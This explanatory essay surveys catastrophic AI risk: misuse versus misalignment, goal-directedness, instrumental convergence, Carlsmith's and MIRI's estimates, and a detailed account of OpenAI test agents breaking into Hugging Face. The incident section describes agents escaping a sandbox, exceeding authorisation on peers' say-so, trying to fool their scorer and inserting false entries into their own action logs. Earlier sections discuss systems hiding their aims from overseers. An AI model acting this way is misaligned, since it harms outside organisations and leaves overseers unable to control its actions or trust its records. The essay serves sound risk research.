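# AI catastrophe with and without deliberate misuse, and what each threat assumes about capability growth

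## What separates misuse from an AI acting on its own objectives?

Research on catastrophic AI risk deals mainly with two kinds of event. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to do great harm. In the other kind, an AI system causes harm by pursuing something its developers never intended. Researchers describe both with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could come about, including the actor, the means and the conditions. Both kinds can cause the same damage, so the damage alone does not show which one has happened.

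An AI system could shut down a country's power grid for weeks on human orders, while pursuing an objective of its own, or through a fault. A criminal gang could instruct a system to find and exploit weak points in the grid's software, then demand a ransom. A system given some unrelated task might break into the grid's computers, unasked, to use their processing power, and bring the grid down in the process. A faulty system authorized to run the grid could send a command that overloads it, without predicting the blackout. Hospitals would lose power in all three cases, but the remedies differ: police work for the gang, retraining or shutdown for the system that sought processing power, and better testing for the faulty one.

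Small versions of the second and third routes have already occurred, and neither was easy to identify from outside. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its servers. The company did not know which model powered the agent. It guessed either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable model with none, and both possibilities suggested a human attacker. Five days later OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, reported that its own models had carried out the break-in after escaping a test environment to look for the test's solutions.

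The faulty-system case is less clear. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services, went down for 13 hours after engineers let an AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that the tool's solution was to delete and rebuild the environment. Amazon disputes that interpretation and, according to Fortune (2026), blames user error.

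### Who intends the harm, and who knows of it

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy. It sorts such routes into four areas of risk, based on who has bad intent and who knows that harm will follow. The examples in the table come from the paper.

| Area | Who has bad intent | Does the AI system know of the harm? | Example |
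|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | It may or may not | A hacker gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system | Yes | An AI system gives answers that survive human checking, though it knows them to be wrong |
| Mistake | Nobody | No | An AI agent running a power grid is unaware that a line needs maintenance, and burns it out |
| Structural risk | Nobody | No single agent is at fault | AI systems take over more and more political and economic decisions, and humanity gradually loses control |

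On this definition, misuse must both cause harm and go against the developer's intent, which excludes cases where the developer does the harm. Grey and Segerie (2025) define misuse more broadly in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, as any case where humans, whether individuals, corporations or states, intentionally deploy AI to cause harm. The broader definition suits the study of catastrophe better because the people who control the strongest systems are among those best placed to cause one.

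Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment depends on the word "know", which they use very broadly. They count a harmful output as misaligned if it has "intrinsic reasons" that the system's designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must lie somewhere in the system or its training. A factor counts even if the system can't put it into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. If an AI system tells a joke about death to a user without having been told that the user is at a funeral, the result is a mistake rather than misalignment.

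By this test, a loan-screening model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned. So is a stock-trading system that training has led to "honestly believe" its insider trading is legitimate. Misalignment therefore covers much more than AI takeover, in which AI systems gain irreversible power over humanity, and most misaligned behaviour is far from catastrophic.

Mistakes and structural risks differ in how long they take to develop. A mistake comes from a short run of outputs, while the surrounding world stays roughly the same. A structural risk builds up over long enough that people could in principle counteract it, but changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering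 already handles human mistakes well. But they allow that a research system might invent a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, or that military competition might lead to the use of AI where a single error is disastrous.

They also warn that the four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its parameters off the developer's servers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Grey and Segerie acknowledge the same of their own scheme, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many fit no single category.

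The overlap is less of a problem than it might seem, because Shah and colleagues group risks by the remedies they call for rather than by outcome. For example, they class loss of control as misuse if someone brings it about on purpose, as misalignment if an AI system does so against its developers' wishes, and as structural risk if people drift into it. People also disagree about whether the distinction between misuse and misalignment is worth keeping, and the answer depends largely on how far the same safeguards work against both.

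### What it means for an AI system to have an objective

A system has an objective when it steers events towards a particular outcome and changes course when something gets in the way. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives the standard account from philosophy and computer science, in which an agent acts on its beliefs and desires together. Beliefs represent how things are, and desires represent a target state to be achieved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a simpler definition: a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program meets this definition because it prefers winning to losing. It also changes course, switching to another line of attack when its opponent blocks the first.

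The chess program's designers chose its objective. A language model, a system trained to predict and produce text, can also get an objective from its instructions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that even a model with no further training will act in a goal-directed way if the software around it gives it a goal at every step, because the model then produces what a person with that goal would plausibly have written.

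Training can also instil an objective that nobody chose. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system that is rewarded whenever its code goes into use, and that learns the goal of getting code into use rather than the goal of writing good code. The two goals lead to the same behaviour until the system finds a way to get bad code accepted. An AI system's "own" objective means only an aim that its developers did not intend and would not endorse.

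Saying that an AI acts on its own objectives does not require claiming that it is conscious. List adapts a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the intentional stance. The test is whether treating a system as an agent with beliefs and desires explains its behaviour well. For Dennett, to be an agent is to pass this test, while List treats passing as evidence of agency, much as the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Either way, the test concerns what the system does and leaves open whether it experiences anything. Describing a system in terms of algorithms also does not rule out describing it in terms of goals, just as political scientists explain votes by preferences even though voters' behaviour comes from firing neurons. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls language models "quasi-agents"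 with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires", terms that let people discuss such behaviour without first settling whether there is a mind behind it.

Some critics doubt that language models have even this much. A model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, which suggests that it is a "stochastic parrot" that strings together statistically likely text and has no stable internal states. In reply, List cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that an accurate internal map of the world helps with predicting text, so training may well produce one. Experiments can test whether it has. Gurnee and Tegmark, whom List also cites, found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates. This is decent evidence for something like beliefs, but little evidence about desires, which are what matters for misalignment.

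Measuring desires is harder. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that neither of the two available methods, inferring goals from behaviour and probing for them in a model's internal states, gives an objective measurement. A score shows only how well a formal model of a goal-seeker fits the system. Threat models can still be useful, because they need a prediction of what a system will do and a well-fitting description can provide one. Confident claims about which goal a particular system has are harder to defend, since several goals may fit the same behaviour equally well and predict different behaviour only in a situation that nobody has tested.

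Good behaviour does not rule out a misaligned objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with such an objective may look competent and helpful because looking helpful serves that objective. The paper also cautions against assuming too readily that a system has a misaligned objective, and judges the evidence for deliberate "AI scheming" to be limited and often anecdotal.

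### Grades of catastrophe

"Catastrophe" covers a wide range, but a reasonable floor is harm beyond what ordinary institutions can absorb, such as mass death or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A weeks-long national blackout could cause that much harm. Shah and colleagues set no figure and describe "severe harm" as an incident consequential enough to harm humanity significantly.

Grey and Segerie set a higher threshold, calling a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but leaves recovery possible. Their historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Influenza killed well under a tenth of the people then alive, so "affects" has to include more than deaths. Their more severe category is existential risk, from which humanity could never recover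 its full potential. It includes extinction, as well as survival under AI systems or a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove.

Threat models differ in how far up this scale they reach. The gang that blacks out a country wants a ransom, so it needs a society still able to pay. The attack might go far beyond what the gang planned, but the gang has no motive to cause extinction. An engineered pandemic could fall almost anywhere on the scale. An AI takeover is at the top by definition, even if it kills few people, because its permanence makes it existential.

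The grades also differ in what people can learn from them. After a ruinous blackout, investigators can find the cause and engineers can fix it, but as Grey and Segerie point out, nobody can do that after an existential catastrophe. Shah and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem, an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them.

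### Four properties of capability growth

Every threat model also assumes something about how AI improves. Talk of "fast progress" tends to run together four properties that can vary separately.

Capability level is what AI systems can do at a given time, however long they took to get there. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, starts from a capability level when discussing danger. He uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. That speed is part of the system's capability level and doesn't measure how quickly AI is improving.

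Growth speed is how much capability rises per month or year. A town has time to stack sandbags if a river rises two metres over a month, but not if it rises that much overnight. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further off. A later arrival would leave more time to prepare for the same level of capability.

Shah and colleagues assume that AI progress is approximately continuous, meaning that general capability makes no large jumps as computing power, data and research effort gradually increase. They make no such assumption about progress over calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research themselves, research effort would soar, and capability could leap from one month to the next while still rising smoothly with that effort.

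Their assumption allows for sudden improvements if they are rare, each is confined to a narrow skill, and none takes a system from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the leading developers to everyone else. AI capabilities spread as prices fall, as rivals catch up, and through open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. After the break-in at Hugging Face, its staff first gave the attack records to leading commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests. They then analyzed the records on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. At that point they could not rule out that the attacker was also using an open-weight model.

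## How could an AI system cause a catastrophe that nobody asked for?

The standard argument for how an AI system could take over without anyone asking it to has five steps. First, training gives the system an aim that its developers did not intend. Second, the system can plan towards that aim over long periods. Third, its plans include gaining power, because power helps with almost any aim. Fourth, it behaves well for as long as people could stop it. Fifth, by the time it stops behaving well, it is capable enough to take over. Some of these steps require a more capable system than others.

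| Step | Capability level it needs |
|---|---|
| Training instils an unintended aim | None in particular |
| The system plans towards the aim | Enough to carry out a long plan and repair it when something goes wrong |
| Power would serve the aim | None for the claim itself, though a system must understand how power works to act on it |
| The system hides the aim | Enough to work out what its overseers check and how they would react |
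| The system succeeds | Enough to defeat human institutions and any AI systems helping them |

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compares an AI system that plans in pursuit of its own aim with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas such a system would be working against the people trying to contain it.

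### Where an unintended aim comes from

Specification gaming is one of two sources of misalignment that Shah and colleagues identify. It occurs when the developers' instructions or rewards contain a flaw and the system learns to exploit it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

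In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns the wrong aim even though the reward may be good, because more than one aim would earn that reward during training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue collecting keys as a goal alongside opening chests, and in a new environment full of keys it gathered them and ignored the chests. A better reward would have fixed the tomato agent, but the key collector needed more varied training, including places where extra keys were useless.

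Both agents were simple programs, so a system does not need advanced capabilities to develop an unintended aim. Thorstad sees their simplicity as a reason for doubt. Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. He argues that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing are much less likely to misread an instruction so badly, and that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to what a catastrophe would require.

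This is a good reply to stories in which an AI system misunderstands its orders, but a weaker one to the worry that a system might understand them and have a different aim, because such a system would give the same answer to Thorstad's question. *The Problem* (2024), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the subject for two decades, makes this distinction, arguing that a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values.

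MIRI expects an AI system's goals to differ from the ones its developers intended, because developers train on behaviour and cannot directly set what produces it. Its essay compares training with natural selection, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. The analogy is limited because, as Carlsmith notes, nobody steered human evolution, whereas developers control much of how they build an AI system and can retrain it when they see a problem.

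### How a system could come to hide its aim

Retraining works only if developers notice the problem. Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system knows that its long-term goal differs from what people want and deliberately disempowers humans to achieve it.

In their account, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and rising capability combine to produce such a system. No reward captures exactly what developers want, so a system that deceives its overseers can score higher than an honest one. Training may then reinforce habits that are useful in many situations, such as acquiring resources, seeking influence and hiding bad behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation could turn these habits into lasting aims. As its capability rises, the system becomes able to plan, including how to look good during training.

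An imaginary coding system that learned to get its code into use, rather than to write good code, shows how a catastrophe nobody asked for could unfold. It begins by writing efficient code with mediocre tests that are easy to pass. As its developers gain confidence, they give it more permissions and check its work less. It then slips in a change with a security hole that lets it put later code into use without review.

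Shah and colleagues think that planning is very likely to emerge as capability rises, and that specification gaming is common and hard to avoid. They are least sure that goal misgeneralisation will produce harmful long-term goals, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. This could happen because AI systems tend to learn robust, high-level concepts, and a goal based on such concepts could carry over to much longer tasks, but as of 2025 they had not yet seen it. The main uncertainty about deceptive alignment is therefore how goals generalise, and greater capability alone does not resolve it.

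Such a system would behave well in training because doing so would serve its aim, so its good behaviour would not expose it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, has made one version of this argument. *Threat Model Literature Review* objects that although a deceptive strategy would score well, it isn't clear why training would be likely to find one.

Attempts to remove deception can also backfire. Carlsmith points out that a model penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies its developers would detect.

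### Why power would serve almost any aim

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same means. It goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom argued that some means would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

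Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists commonly proposed instrumental goals, which would help an AI system achieve many different final goals. They include staying in operation, keeping its final goals unchanged, acquiring resources and information, improving its own thinking, and keeping options open. Most of these are ways of gaining or keeping power. Staying in operation is the plainest case. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once someone switches it off, so the task gives it a reason to stay on even if it has no survival instinct.

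The claim that an AI system would try to keep its goals unchanged is more contentious. Bostrom's example is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. If someone changed that goal to minimizing the number of paperclips, the world would probably end up with fewer, so its current goal gives it a reason to resist the change. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. By contrast, Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards preserving them.

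The argument also assumes that a system can be highly intelligent without having good aims, since otherwise a clever enough system would drop a harmful aim by itself. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not persuade it that it should win. This shows that a highly intelligent system could have harmful aims, but not how often training would produce one.

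### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. Thorstad sets out their model in a slightly simplified form. An agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is how well an agent starting there can expect to do from then on:

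Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most total discounted reward the agent can get from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which is subtracted because power concerns the future. E is the average over the different rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues proved two main results. The first is that if one state offers all the possible futures of another, perhaps under different labels, and maybe more, it has at least as much power as the other on "most" ways of assigning the rewards. The second is that, under certain conditions, moving to where there are more options is also the best action on most assignments. "Most" here means that, of all the possible ways to rearrange the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour the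 smaller one.

In a small example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places to stay, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three end points. Shutting down is best in the two where shutdown gets the 3, and entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had 99 places to stay and all the rewards were different, shutting down would be best in only 1% of arrangements.

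Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that care about the distant future almost as much as the present would gather resources at humanity's expense, but the theorems do not prove this. "Power" in the model also does not mean power over people. As Thorstad points out, an agent that wanted to help humanity or save the whales would also seek to put itself in a better position to do so.

Thorstad's deeper objection is to using a count of states to predict behaviour. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem favours going there over staying in the room. Someone could reply that a sensible agent would see Dreamland as another way of being switched off, but they would then no longer be using the number of states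 to predict what the agent does.

Training does not assign values at random. Similarly, someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her could not easily have ended up with the reverse preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes creates many more possible rankings that put a crime first, but it doesn't make that person more likely to commit one. We can therefore conclude little about trained systems from the theorems without knowing which aims training tends to produce. The theorems also do not show that those aims will be good.

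Tarsney defends a more modest version of the thesis without relying on Turner and colleagues' model of rewards. If one option lets an agent achieve everything that another does and more, it is at least as good whatever the agent's goal. Many real options can't be ranked this way. A fortune and an army, for example, each make some things possible that the other doesn't, so which is more useful depends on the goal. But Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would let them bring about almost any outcome. The power step is therefore much more informative about very capable systems than about weak ones.

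### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. The estimate concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true. The last column shows what the total would be if that row's premise were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

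| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
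| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. Halving any one of them halves the total. The two 40% figures leave the most room for an increase. Doubling either one brings the total to about 10%, and doubling both brings it to about 21%. If someone is certain that these systems will be feasible and that people will want to build them, but accepts Carlsmith's other figures, the total is still just under 10%. News about capability therefore can't raise the estimate above 10% unless it also changes people's views on alignment or on humanity's ability to respond.

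Carlsmith is unsure about the alignment premise because training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it, and because ordinary testing should expose many problems before release. But people might still be tempted to use a risky system if it were useful. Carlsmith compares such a system to engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than any human, that will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. During a pandemic, somebody would use the chimpanzees, even knowing that the animals might take power if they got the chance.

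Losing control of AI entirely is a much bigger step than a costly disaster. By the time AI had caused a trillion dollars in damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, governments would have strong reasons to act. But many misaligned systems competing with one another could leave people as powerless as a single system that ruled the world.

The 5% estimate is imprecise, as Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. It is also a lower bound, since such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for this. People also rarely assign a premise a probability near 100%, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the estimate. To check for this, Carlsmith condensed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about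 5%, although Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Doubling the probability of either 40% premise would account for the change.

### Would a system seek that much power?

An agent can want some power without wanting all of it. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the law matter too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country may seek power without destroying every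 competitor, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin challenges the link between power and goals more directly. Whether an action promotes a goal depends on what the agent would otherwise do. Seizing the world should therefore be compared with an alternative such as gaining a moderate amount of power, and it has costs as well as benefits. Sharadin argues that for many goals, seizing the world would be no better than the moderate alternative.

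Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that taking control becomes easier as capability grows, and might be easy for a hypothetical system far better than humans at every kind of intellectual work. They also distinguish between closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, which need only moderate resources, and open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure. Open-ended goals have no limit in space or time, so more resources always help. They expect developers to face strong incentives to build systems with such goals.

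They add that a system might seek power even if it had better ways of pursuing its goal, because a fast system with many actions available would not necessarily have to choose between them. Drinking water may be the most important thing a person does to stay alive, but people look after their health in other ways too.

These replies work best against Sharadin and are weaker against Thorstad's bank robbery example, in which the agent is deterred by something else it values, not by the effort. A system that cared about people might not want to take over even if doing so were easy. But if its main goal were open-ended, it might care somewhat about people and still find that enough progress towards that goal outweighs them. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping" and sees no good reason to expect systems with such lopsided values. The dispute therefore depends on what aims training produces, and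 in particular on whether those aims have limits.

Gallow questions whether most goals favour power even to a moderate degree. He finds that an agent with random desires would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and choosing options that give it more choices later, but not towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

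Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer Gallow only in a footnote, where they object that Gallow's paper mostly deals with single decisions, while the dangerous cases involve a series of them. This is fair, because an agent acquires resources for what it can do with them later. They add that Gallow's short discussion of such series does not contradict instrumental convergence, and a bias towards having more choices does sound rather like a bias towards power. But according to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. It is therefore not obvious that an agent biased towards keeping its options open would try to take over the world.

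### Systems as bundles of habits

All of this assumes that an advanced system would have a final goal. It might instead have many learned rules of thumb that apply in different situations and compete with one another. The idea draws on model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience which actions earn rewards in which situations. The rewards change the system's parameters, but they need not give it the goal of getting rewards, or any other goal. Much quick, intuitive human behaviour seems to work this way. If advanced AI did too, a tendency to acquire things in one setting might never turn into a plan to control everything.

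Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this kind of training can still produce a planner, because a network can learn to plan internally if planning earns rewards. Planning is also useful for so many tasks that they expect any generally intelligent system to do it. A planner could then work out on its own that power is useful.

They think an AI system's habits could be dangerous even if it doesn't plan, because training keeps the habits that work, and some of those may involve gaining power. They suggest in support that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, perhaps because life had taught them that power over others is useful. This is speculative. They also appeal to theorems by Turner and colleagues, which are open to Thorstad's objection that training does not pick aims at random. Their point about planning is stronger, because developers want systems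 that can finish long, unfamiliar tasks, and fixed habits are poorly suited to those.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that systems that rely on habits or have closed-ended goals may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking than people sometimes assume, although nobody has confirmed this in complex environments. They still consider a misaligned superintelligence too dangerous to build, even if every theory about its behaviour turned out to be wrong. Similarly, few people would feel safe if superintelligent aliens were on their way to Earth and nobody could predict what they wanted.

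### The claim that catastrophe is the default

MIRI makes a much stronger claim than Carlsmith, or Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. It expects human extinction if anyone uses anything like current methods to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments soon respond aggressively.

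MIRI argues that to plan and complete a long task when surprises arise, a system has to keep returning to its objective and find ways around obstacles. MIRI regards this as essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal, so it concludes that companies cannot build systems that do such work well without also building systems that treat human interference as another obstacle. For example, a system with the goal of pushing a ball up a hill would try to get around a person in its way, just as it would a wall.

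The next part of the case is that developers would almost certainly fail to instil the right goal, because they cannot reliably put a particular goal into a system or check that it is there. A superintelligence with some other goal could then wipe people out without hating them. It might use the resources they need to live, kill them because they could build a rival, or expand its industry until waste heat made the planet uninhabitable.

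MIRI uses the example of horses to answer some people's argument that such a system would keep humans around as trading partners because even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade. Once people had cars, they did not keep trading with horses, whose survival came to depend on whether people cared about them.

On whether people could resist, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that physical experiments would slow them down, but expects them to need fewer experiments and to favour very small machines that they could test quickly. MIRI's argument that an AI that wants power could win it therefore depends on an extremely high level of capability, well above the one in Carlsmith's premises.

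That difference explains part of the gap between the two estimates. Carlsmith's 5% also allows for nobody building dangerous systems before 2070, while MIRI describes what happens if development continues unchecked. But the remaining disagreement is large. If the last of Carlsmith's six premises stays at 95%, the other five would each need a probability of about 99% for the total to reach 90%.

MIRI's confidence rests partly on the claim that most possible goals would be very bad for humanity, so a goal picked at random would almost certainly be one of them. Thorstad's objection to counting applies here too, because developers do not pick goals at random. MIRI has to argue that training nearly always fails to produce the goals developers intend, despite the control it gives them. The evolution analogy gives some reason to worry about that, but it does not come close to establishing a figure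 like 99%.

MIRI also doubts that testing weaker systems would show developers their mistake in time, because a system with no chance of taking over is in a very different position from one that has a chance. The essay compares such tests to watching someone play a board game to judge whether they would abuse high office. Carlsmith is more hopeful because weaker systems are worse at judging when they will get caught. If their training methods are failing, some of these systems should show it while people can still correct them.

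## What have AI systems done without being asked?

AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers and spent other people's money without anyone telling them to. No known case has come close to a catastrophe. The most serious publicly known case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It is unusually well documented because OpenAI let outside investigators read the agents' messages and written reasoning.

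### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string called the "flag". The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

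The fullest account of what happened next is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried it out with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which is a flaw in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another came from those 198.

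On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could read its notes and left a request for help there. Within hours more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 had used it, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. Some agents began to organise the others. One of them sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on.

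Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They spent most of the following days looking for ways to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag.

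The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier test runs, which could contain clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack, including over 90% of those that already used the board regularly. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

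The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained administrator control of a group of research computers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start halting the test. One of its teams had already seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what the agents were doing.

### What the agents wrote about their reasons

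METR obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning these models write out before they act. The investigators found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents refused to take part, and others objected only to particular tactics. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. The agents would have sent the email from a computer they had hacked, and they apparently objected less to the hacking. Ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered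 alerting a human, and none that tried.

Messages from other agents could override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. OpenAI trains some of its agents to work in teams and believes the unauthorised contact started as an extension of that training. If so, this was a form of goal misgeneralisation, since the agents had learned to cooperate and did so in a setting where their developers did not want it.

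METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time. About 60% were mainly seeking information about the scorer, while about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. Some agents also put the group ahead of their own task. In one experiment, a volunteer agent had to take down its own target program with no way of restoring it, which would almost certainly make the volunteer fail its task. The agent authorising the experiment told the volunteer to go ahead only "if you accept permadeath". The volunteer went ahead, believing that the scorer would fail it anyway.

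At least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain false entries that agents inserted. All the false entries METR found were small trials. In their reasoning, the agents wrote about deceiving the automated scorer and seldom mentioned people, but human investigators were relying on the same records.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

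The circumstances were unusual because OpenAI was running the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, the assigned task was itself hacking, and an agent stuck on an impossible task could do little except give up or cheat. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

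That is a large reduction, so the incident is a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. But the behaviour was not limited to one experimental model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and the other 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The investigation also had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. Their remit ended on 13 July, before the agents gained control of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR says the report omits nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

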